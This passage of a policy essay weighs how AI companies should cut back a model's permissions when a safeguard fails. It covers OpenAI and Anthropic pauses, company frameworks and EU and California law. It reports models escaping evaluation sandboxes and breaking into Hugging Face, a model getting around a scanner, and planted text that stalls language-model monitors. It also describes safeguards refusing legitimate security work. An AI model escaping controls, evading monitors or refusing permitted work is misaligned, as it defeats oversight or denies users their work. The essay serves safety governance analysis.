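| Ease of weaponization | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | The technique is already widely known |

By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on the first two criteria. It might score higher on the third, because Anthropic described one version as essentially a request to read some code and fix its flaws. So two people using the same scale could still disagree about how urgent the case was if they weighted the criteria differently.

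For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are using to cripple power grids, Anthropic promises to start deploying "preliminary mitigations" as soon as it has confirmed the severity. It is also setting up a team to watch the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock. The proposal does not specify the mitigations. A scope rule would do so by stating in advance which tasks or users would be cut off at each level of severity.

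### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI's pauses in 2026 applied to models in development and models that its own staff used. It first paused staff use of a model that had got around a scanner. It made broader pauses after an incident in July, when models in a cybersecurity evaluation got past the controls separating them from the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

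OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company responded by stopping its most advanced models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with possible internet access. OpenAI soon restored a more limited way to execute code, then reviewed each workload separately to decide whether it could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from trial and feedback, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. The largest planned run stayed on hold for longer.

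OpenAI prioritized safety and alignment work when moving to more secure environments. This made sense because a company that stops all its work also stops the research it needs to repair its safeguards.

Under the August document, a monitor that detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary alerts the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

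The next incident tested these arrangements on September 20, when a research model gained limited internet access during training. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) reports that the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but stopping the run took two and a half hours. *小螺号｜OpenAI呼吁“踩刹车”背后* (罗, 2026) reports that the planned automatic stop did not work, staff were unsure whether to pause, and one monitor did not cover that training environment.

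If the 30-minute rule applied to this alert, the stop took about five times as long as it should have. Detection was quick, and the delay came afterwards. A company therefore has to test its response as well as its monitors, for example by planting a false alert and measuring the time until the agent stops.

OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1. ChatGPT and the public API kept running, according to 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), and the company decided not to restart the affected training run. It also held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes the company's head of safety systems as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

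OpenAI had promised to resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. When it resumed, it barred internet access during the training of its most advanced models, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. Confidence is a weak condition for ending a restriction because it depends on who is asked and how much they want to continue.

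OpenAI had used a more concrete test earlier in the year, before it let staff use the model that had got around a scanner again. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, this time with the new safeguards on. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. This tests the safeguards against the failure that prompted them, although the model may behave differently in a replay.

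### Controls that stop the model when they fail

In November, OpenAI set out its revised arrangements in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. The company relies on different safeguards at different stages, as 日本時事新聞 summarises:

| Stage | Main safeguards |
|---|---|
| Research | Isolation and monitoring |
| Use by staff | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring |
| Public release | Alignment, classifiers and later investigation |

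Alignment here means training the model to behave as intended. OpenAI does not yet trust alignment to prevent harm during research, so it relies mainly on isolation. The same failure can therefore matter more at one stage than at another. A gap in isolation should stop a research run, but it matters less once staff use the model in their daily work, because the model then has internet access anyway.

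A central system called Control Room can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. It acts on the computers that run the model, so it works even if a researcher's program has no stop function. If Control Room becomes unavailable, the output of the most advanced research models stops.

This last arrangement is close to an entry in a scope rule, because losing a specific safeguard automatically triggers a restriction fixed in advance. It is also the simplest possible entry, since it removes everything at once. A complete halt is easier to accept in research, where it delays work and costs money, than in a service that customers depend on.

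The 35 seconds begin when someone or something gives the order, so they exclude the time people spend deciding, which can be much longer. OpenAI has partly addressed this by making the system stop work automatically if monitoring detects that a research model has reached the internet.

### Anthropic's pauses

In July and August, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 records of cybersecurity evaluations and disclosed three cases of its own in which models had got out of test environments because of misconfigured networks. 北京商报 reports that the company moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work, froze the configuration of some training environments, and paused nonessential training.

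Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic argued in August that its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that he may extend the delay if he is not satisfied with progress on safety and security by January.

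Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes the aim as ensuring that safety and security measures keep up with development. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that stopping AI development would be neither feasible nor desirable, but that developers need to slow down enough to manage the risks.

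This decision is about releasing a new model and does not change the models customers already use. That can be consistent, because a filter that is good enough for one model may be too weak for a more capable one. But if Anthropic discovers a weakness in its filters while preparing a new model, it has to check separately whether it also affects the models already in use.

Making the end of the pause conditional on the quality of the filters is better than setting a date in advance. But filters can always improve a little, so outsiders can judge whether Anthropic has met the condition only if they know how good the filters have to be.

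### What the companies' frameworks require

Leading AI companies publish frameworks for handling severe risks. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compared these frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found that they include commitments to halt development if dangerous capabilities emerge before suitable safeguards are in place.

Stricter safeguards are usually triggered by a new capability. OpenAI requires safeguards before it deploys a model with "High" capability, and also during development if a model reaches "Critical". In September 2026, it put a model in the "Critical" category for the first time because of its cybersecurity abilities, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. A scope rule applies instead when the model stays the same but its safeguards get weaker.

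Both situations leave a dangerous capability without adequate safeguards, so a company that takes its framework seriously should restrict a model when a necessary safeguard fails. But OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does not specify which tasks or users to remove then, and OpenAI's leaders make the final decision. OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, according to Axios.

OpenAI has since argued in its guidelines on safety cases that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The word "continuing" matters because the safety argument has to hold throughout the run and could stop holding partway through.

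Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, as it stood in 2025, set out a graded response for when a model needed safeguards that the company could not provide at once. The company could take interim steps, such as blocking some answers or switching to a less capable model for one subject. If these were not enough, it would replace the model with a weaker one. The policy left the choice of steps to the company's leaders. Anthropic substantially rewrote the policy in early 2026.

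The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also starts from capability levels. The company reviews a safety case before it releases a model that has reached one of these levels, and may update the safeguards afterwards. If such a model poses an unmitigated material risk to public safety, the company aims to inform the appropriate authorities. The framework has no timetable for restricting a released model after a safeguard fails.

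### What the laws require

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, broadly the most capable ones, to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. The Act defines a serious incident by the harm it causes, such as a death, major disruption of critical infrastructure or serious damage to property. Since August 2026, the European Commission has also had the power to make a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

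A voluntary code of practice explains how providers can comply. If a signatory finds that a model's risks are no longer acceptable, it must take appropriate measures, which can include restricting or withdrawing the model. The code also sets deadlines for first reporting a serious incident to the authorities, from two days for a major disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms. It sets no fixed limit on how long a model may run with a broken safeguard.

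California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Most of these incidents involve actual harm. The exception, which comes close to a safeguard failure, is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke this. The definition does not cover a monitor that simply crashes.

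OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* connects the company's procedures with both laws. It applies to OpenAI's released models and, in some cases, to internal use where a model might circumvent oversight.

| Rule | Is a failed safeguard a trigger? | Is the restriction fixed in advance? | Deadline | Notice to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's jailbreak commitments | Yes, if the jailbreak is significant | No | Immediate start for the worst cases | US government |
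| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Not by itself | No | None for a failure | Under a separate policy, where possible and appropriate |
| OpenAI's research controls | Yes, including loss of Control Room | Yes, a pause or a stop | 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm | Under the same policy |
| Google DeepMind's framework | Not by itself | No | None for a failure | Authorities, if an unmitigated risk is material |
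| EU AI Act and code | Only through its effect on risk or harm | No, but the code lists options | 2 to 15 days to report an incident | AI Office |
| California's SB 53 | Only in narrow cases | No | 15 days or 24 hours to report | State authorities |

A developer covered by both laws would probably have no incident to report under either if its misuse classifier failed for six hours while its model kept answering, as long as nobody came to harm and the model did not cause the failure. The developer would still have to consider whether the failure had changed its risk assessment, but it could decide for itself what the model may do in the meantime.

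Under SB 53, California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own published framework. If such a developer's framework limited what its AI system may do when safeguards fail, that limit would become a legal obligation. The penalty may also discourage companies from writing such specific rules.

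## Whether the aviation rule suits AI

A company that risks a fine for breaking its own scope rule should first ask whether such a rule suits AI at all. The case for one depends on six premises:

1. The company knows what each safeguard contributes.
2. Some uses of the system do not need the safeguard that failed.
3. The company can separate those uses from the rest.
4. No opponent chooses when a safeguard fails.
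5. The people who declare a safeguard working do not profit from keeping the service open.
6. Restricting the system lowers total harm, including harm outside the company.

Airlines can rely on most of these, but each is open to a serious objection in AI. The objections have different consequences. A company that can't tell which uses are safe without a classifier can still switch everything off. But if restricting the system does more harm than good, switching everything off would also be a mistake.

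### Knowing what a safeguard contributes

The heating on a 737's wings does the same job for as long as the aircraft flies, but an AI company may replace its model several times a year and its classifiers more often. Any of these changes can alter what a safeguard catches. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) similarly criticize the EU's AI Act, arguing that it rests on a tacit assumption that systems have clear boundaries and fairly stable risks, which fits agents badly.

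A company can also overestimate its knowledge because it writes its own tests. *Trust Is Not a Score* (Zabolotnii, 2026) tested a set of checks on the files that a coding agent wants to change. The first tests used 87 violations written by the same person as the checks. The checks missed seven of them, and none after a correction. OpenAI's coding agent Codex, which saw only the policy and a general description of the checks, then wrote 79 new violations, and the checks missed 35. Some of the 35 were flaws in the test or outside what the checks were meant to catch. Without those, the checks still missed 16 of 62, or about a quarter.

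The company can apply a scope rule despite some of this ignorance, because the rule requires only a list of the harms that would get through without the safeguard, not an exact catch rate. The company could take 500 requests that its classifier blocked last month and replay them on a test copy without the classifier. If the other safeguards stop 450, the remaining 50 show which permissions depend on the classifier. This test wouldn't reveal harms that the classifier also misses, but losing the classifier doesn't make those any worse.

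To handle frequent changes, each entry in the scope table can list the model and safeguard versions it applies to, and expire when they change. If a safeguard then fails before anyone has tested the new combination, the agent drops to the smallest scope. This is a problem for a company that updates its model every month but tests every quarter, since most of its entries would usually be out of date. Entries that remove access stay valid longer than entries that depend on a model's behavior, because they work whichever model runs the agent. A company that changes its models more often should therefore rely more on entries that remove access.

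### Uses that do not need the safeguard

An aircraft without wing heating can stay in dry air for a whole flight, but a conversation can change subject in one message. A customer who asks about oven cleaner may go on to ask about poisonous gas. Open-ended chat with a highly capable model may therefore have no uses that are safe without a classifier. If so, the table's entry for a failed classifier would be "off", and the company would gain nothing over a simple shutdown.

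Narrow deployments offer more choice in how a system responds when its safeguards fail. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) proposes a design for the software that runs agents, in which the response depends on the use. A customer-support assistant may give limited answers, while a controller in a safety-critical system may halt. The software also records that the system is in a degraded mode, so that nobody mistakes it for normal operation.

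A provider of general-purpose chat could also switch everyone to a fallback model. Anthropic already sends the requests that Fable 5's classifiers flag to a weaker model, and it could send all requests there if the classifiers went down. This would work only if the weaker model were acceptable without those classifiers.

*Beyond Component Testing* (2026), a survey of ways to validate AI agents, found that the field still lacks a unified specification for safe stops and graceful degradation (losing functions in planned steps).

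### Harmless requests that look harmful

Even if some uses are safe, the company has to let those continue while it blocks the rest, which is difficult even when its classifiers work. Mike Loukides had used Claude daily for a couple of months to read about a dozen technology sites and pick out the day's important articles. In August 2026 he wrote that this had suddenly stopped working, and he blamed new safeguards.

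Security work is harder still, because a harmless request and a harmful one can be identical. ./techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026) is an engineer's angry account of asking Claude Code to look for weaknesses in his own product. It found one, but a safeguard stopped it from completing the repair. He could have applied for an exemption, but that meant waiting several working days and showing identification. Instead, he used GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, which confirmed the weakness and helped him fix it. This is one person's story, but it shows how a restriction by topic can stop people who are trying to prevent harm.

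A scope rule can avoid the problem by separating uses by features that ordinary software can detect, such as the tool, the form or the account. Software can block refunds without assessing why a customer wants one. But such a rule also blocks many harmless uses. And people like this engineer need the same ability that an attacker would want, so the company has to rely on identity checks made before the failure. Attackers may break into approved accounts, which is why an imaginary company in one of O'Brien and colleagues' scenarios decides to cut off its approved customers as well.

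### Attackers who choose when a safeguard fails

The failure rates and time limits that airlines use can't simply be carried over to AI, because they assume that faults and dangers occur independently. A broken valve on an aircraft doesn't make ice more likely, but a thief may deliberately break an AI system's safeguard and strike at that moment.

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Shield to Target*, studied monitors that are themselves language models and reason about each action before allowing it. They found that text planted in a document or web page could keep such a monitor reasoning far longer than necessary. The attack worked on monitors built on eight leading models, making them produce 13 to 63 times as much text as usual. In tests with complete agent systems, delays grew by a factor of up to 148. Where several agents shared a monitor, one planted document could hold up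 all of them. Some more capable models reasoned for even longer, so using one was not a reliable defense.

Zhou and colleagues point out that if the monitor is cut off after a fixed time, the attacker gets an unchecked action when the system fails open, and legitimate users lose the service when it fails closed. Denying service may itself be the attacker's goal. *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (2024) had already shown that people could exploit a safeguard's false alarms to block other users' requests.

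A scope rule makes the first kind of attack much less attractive. If the agent loses access to payments whenever its monitor fails, a thief who disables the monitor gains nothing. He can still interrupt the service, so the company risks a delay instead of a theft. That is usually better when the agent handles money, but it may be worse when the agent answers emergency calls.

Unlike an airline, the company also has to check whether anyone would want the agent to be in one of its restricted states. For example, when the review team is unavailable, the scope table lets the agent issue refunds of up to $50 to the card that paid. A thief might flood the reviewers with cases to bring this about. The limits on the amount, the card and the daily total should make the attack unprofitable, but someone has to check each row of the table for such incentives.

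The company can also confine a restriction to the source of the trouble, for instance by suspending one account or ignoring one document, instead of restricting every customer. When it suspects an attack, it can stop agents immediately and tighten other restrictions too. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of agent safety, describes similar adaptive policies.

Deciding whether to publish the table is also harder for an AI company than for the FAA. The FAA's master lists are public, since they don't help anyone create hazards such as icing. An AI company's table might help attackers, so the company could tell its customers which services they would lose but keep the exact triggers and thresholds confidential.

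A model that can tell when it is not being monitored may behave differently at those times, so a good record under monitoring is not enough to justify giving it a permission without monitoring.

### Who decides that a safeguard works

Airlines are not fully independent judges either, because their own mechanics declare equipment working and the airline earns money from the flight that follows. But a mechanic who falsely certifies a repair can lose their license, the FAA approves the list of equipment a plane may fly without, and its inspectors can examine the records. An engineer who declares a classifier working faces none of these checks.

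Developers can face strong pressure not to restrict a model. O'Brien and colleagues list lost revenue, damage to a company's reputation and legal claims from customers among the reasons a developer may hesitate. A cautious company may also lose customers to a less cautious one. O'Brien and colleagues expect the pressure to grow as more businesses depend on a model. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its model Galactica after three days, before many others could build on them.

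Amodei (2026), who leads Anthropic, acknowledges the problem in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, where he warns that a commercial race to the bottom can make AI's risks more acute. He also concedes that in Anthropic's long risk reports "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit", as Ball (2026) points out in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) goes further and argues that AI developers have violated long-established norms by taking over the decision about how much risk society should accept.

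Companies do sometimes accept commercial costs. In November 2026, for example, Anthropic decided to pause general releases of new frontier models, as Eadicicco reported. This is weaker evidence that companies would accept outages, because holding back a new product takes nothing away from existing customers.

A company can reduce the pressure on its own by keeping its sales staff from lifting restrictions and by changing its contracts. A guarantee of 99.9% availability allows about 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month, so a six-hour shutdown would breach it. O'Brien and colleagues recommend exceptions for such cases, so that a company does not feel pushed to restore a dangerous model.

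Under these measures, the company still judges its own table. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes outside approval modelled on aviation. A regulator would set requirements for each model according to its planned use, with extra conditions for unusual features, as aviation regulators did when they added 32 special conditions for the Airbus A380. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei also takes the FAA as a model. He wants qualified third parties to test the most powerful models for four kinds of risk, and the government to be able to block or reverse a release. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reports that Amodei added a proposal in his November essay for outside evaluators who work inside the company with access like an employee's.

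Outside approval might not be independent. Gardhouse and colleagues warn that the EU's system leaves providers much discretion and gives industry a large role in writing the standards, which could weaken the limits on agents. These proposals also focus on whether a model is safe to release. But an approver who examines a model's safeguards could also ask for the scope table, and an evaluator inside the company could check whether staff follow it. Until then, a company could at least give its table to an outside auditor in advance and report every departure from it.

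### When a restriction causes harm elsewhere

An airline passenger whose flight is canceled can wait or take another one, but people who lose an AI service may have no safe substitute, or may find a dangerous one. Zabolotnii, who favors strict rules, accepts that blocking by default can cause harm through delayed care, downtime and unequal access to scarce human reviewers.

*The safety penalty*, by the security research group Cisco Talos, gives an example from the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. When Hugging Face tried to investigate, its usual AI model refused to help. Staff had to switch to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model with fewer restrictions, which delayed their response. Working safeguards caused this refusal, but an AI company that restricted its model because a classifier had failed could put its customers in the same position.

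O'Brien and colleagues recommend that developers require customers in critical fields to keep a fallback, such as an older system or human staff, and that developers contact those customers first when a restriction begins. A published table would also help, because a hospital that knows which functions may disappear can practice without them, even though the failure itself will come without warning.

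The loss of users is harder to address. Fable 5's suspension in June raised doubts about whether businesses could rely on American AI services, and *Anthropic’s AI blackout gives Zhipu GLM-5.2 a chance to shine* (Shen, 2026) describes the suspension as an opening for a Chinese competitor. *Anthropic Fable 5 的72小时后禁封，彻底引爆了开源AI？* (李, 2026) quotes Yash Patel, head of Applied Compute, who said he had heard from more businesses that did not want to depend on one supplier in the past month than in the previous year. But the article appeared five days after the suspension, so most of that month came before it, and Patel also mentioned rising prices. Neither article measures how many users left because of the suspension.

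When a restriction makes a model refuse a request, some customers' software may send the request to another model within seconds, without the customer deciding to switch. Cisco Talos suggests, as one option for security teams, a program that detects refusals and automatically sends the refused requests to an unrestricted model.

As a rough calculation, suppose that a customer who moves to an unguarded service faces or causes as much extra risk per hour as one who stays with the company while its classifier is down. The company imposes a six-hour restriction that removes all the extra risk, but this annoys some customers enough that they use the unguarded service for the next year. Six hours is 1/1,460 of a year, so if more than one customer in 1,460 leaves, the restriction does more harm than good.

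The calculation probably makes the restriction look worse than it is, because it treats all customers alike. Most people who leave over a short outage intend no harm, so their leaving moves little misuse risk elsewhere. Those who do intend harm could have used an unguarded model all along. Customers also can't get some services elsewhere, since no rival chatbot can issue this company's refunds. The objection is therefore strongest for providers of general-purpose models whose customers can switch easily, especially if restrictions are frequent or long. It is also a reason to restrict no more than safety requires, since a customer who has to use a menu for an afternoon has less reason to leave than one who loses the service for three weeks.

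### Four policies for one outage

Even if a company should do something when a safeguard fails, a fixed table is only one way to respond. Suppose the misuse classifier of the company with one agent crashes at 2 p.m. and works again at 8 p.m., while the action monitor and the reviewers are unaffected. About 2,000 customers an hour contact the agent, or 12,000 during the outage. At 4 p.m., a manufacturer recalls an electric heater the company sells, because it can catch fire, and nobody had planned for a recall during an outage.

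| Policy | Speed | Predictability | Resistance to commercial pressure | Cases nobody foresaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop everything | Seconds | Complete | Strong once it starts, but the cost discourages staff from declaring a failure | No new harm from the agent, but no help either |
| Fixed table | Seconds | High | Strong, because the company decided before it was losing money | Cautious for unlisted states, but blind to gaps in listed ones |
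| Responsible officer | Minutes to hours | Low | Depends on the officer's independence | Good, if the officer is available and informed |
| Risk score | Seconds | Low | Weak if staff can adjust the formula | Good only if the score includes the new danger |

The **stop everything** policy doesn't require the company to work out which uses are safe, so the company can't get that wrong. It would be the best response of the four if the classifier crashed because an intruder was inside the company's systems. In an ordinary crash it is wasteful, because the engineers lose an agent whose code edits the monitor could still check, and all 12,000 customers get prewritten answers. This disruption also gives staff a reason to delay the shutdown in case the classifier recovers by itself.

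**Applying the fixed table** moves customers to menus and forms within seconds, while refunds and code edits continue. The company settled the difficult questions in advance, without time pressure, and its staff have practiced the response. But the table covers only what its writers foresaw. If someone added a comment box to the refund form last week, customers can again send the agent free text, and nothing in the table would alert staff to this. The menus also have no option for reporting a burning heater.

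**A responsible officer could decide.** An officer can understand the recall at once and put staff on the phones. She can also see that a crash just after a software update is probably an accident, while a crash during a wave of strange requests may not be. But she may be slow to act. In a scenario by O'Brien and colleagues, a model starts misbehaving between 1 and 2 a.m., and the team leader orders a full shutdown only after an analysis that ends at 5 a.m., while the chief executive is asleep. Before that, an automatic limit had cut off all but a few essential users. The sales manager can also call the officer every hour until 8 p.m. to argue against her decision, and another officer might have decided differently.

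**Adjusting the scope by a risk score** allows finer distinctions than a table. A score could let a customer of ten years keep chatting while a new account gets the menu, and restore permissions gradually as the classifier recovers. But good signals can cancel out bad ones. Zabolotnii tested a published example of a score that adds up three risk signals, weighted 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25, and refuses an action if the total reaches 0.6. No single signal can trigger a refusal, however serious it is. The score let through 56 of 63 actions that it should have blocked, and all 24 that needed a human reviewer.

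With better settings, the score made exactly the same decisions as a rule that refuses an action if any check fails. Zabolotnii proved when this happens, for signals that are either on or off and that each appear alone in some case. If w₁, w₂ and so on are the weights and τ is the total at which the score refuses, the two rules always agree if and only if

0 < τ ≤ min(w₁, w₂, …)

Any single signal has to be enough for a refusal. A score with these settings is equivalent to a fixed rule, but someone can undo the protection by raising one number slightly. Neither the score nor the rule helps with a danger that no check detects. On the violations that Codex wrote, the well-tuned score and the strict rule missed the same 35.

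If the classifier's output is one of the signals and the software treats a missing value as zero, the risk score falls when the classifier crashes. The software therefore has to treat a missing signal as a sign of risk.

Shajari (2026) makes the best case for continuous adjustment in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, and it does not rely on a single score. In the system the paper describes, an agent's authority shrinks or recovers as the evidence supporting it changes, but never exceeds a preset ceiling. Evidence counts only if it applies to current conditions. For example, a trading agent that passed its tests in calm markets may need human approval once prices start to swing, even though the agent has not changed.

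Under any of the four policies, an action could be approved before the agent's limit falls but still be waiting to be carried out afterward. Shajari's design also addresses this problem. Each change in the agent's authority gets a new number, and every approved action carries the number in force at the time. If an order approved under number 41 is still waiting when the agent's limit falls and the number becomes 42, the system rejects the order and the agent has to ask again. The company could use this to catch refunds that the agent approved at 1:59 p.m. but had not yet sent. Shajari tested the design only in a simulated trading setting and does not claim that the tests show it prevents harm in general.

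The company can combine the policies if it gives each a limited role. Let f(W) be the scope in the fixed table, O the permissions that the officer leaves in place, and G those that the continuous checks leave in place. The agent may then do only what all three allow:

f(W) ∩ O ∩ G

The table takes effect within seconds and sets the most the agent may do. The officer can remove the agent's permission to issue refunds when she discovers the comment box, and the continuous checks can suspend a suspicious account, but neither can add a permission while the sales manager is waiting. The heater recall doesn't require an exception, because the officer can post a prewritten warning on the menu page and have staff answer questions by telephone without allowing the agent to do anything more.
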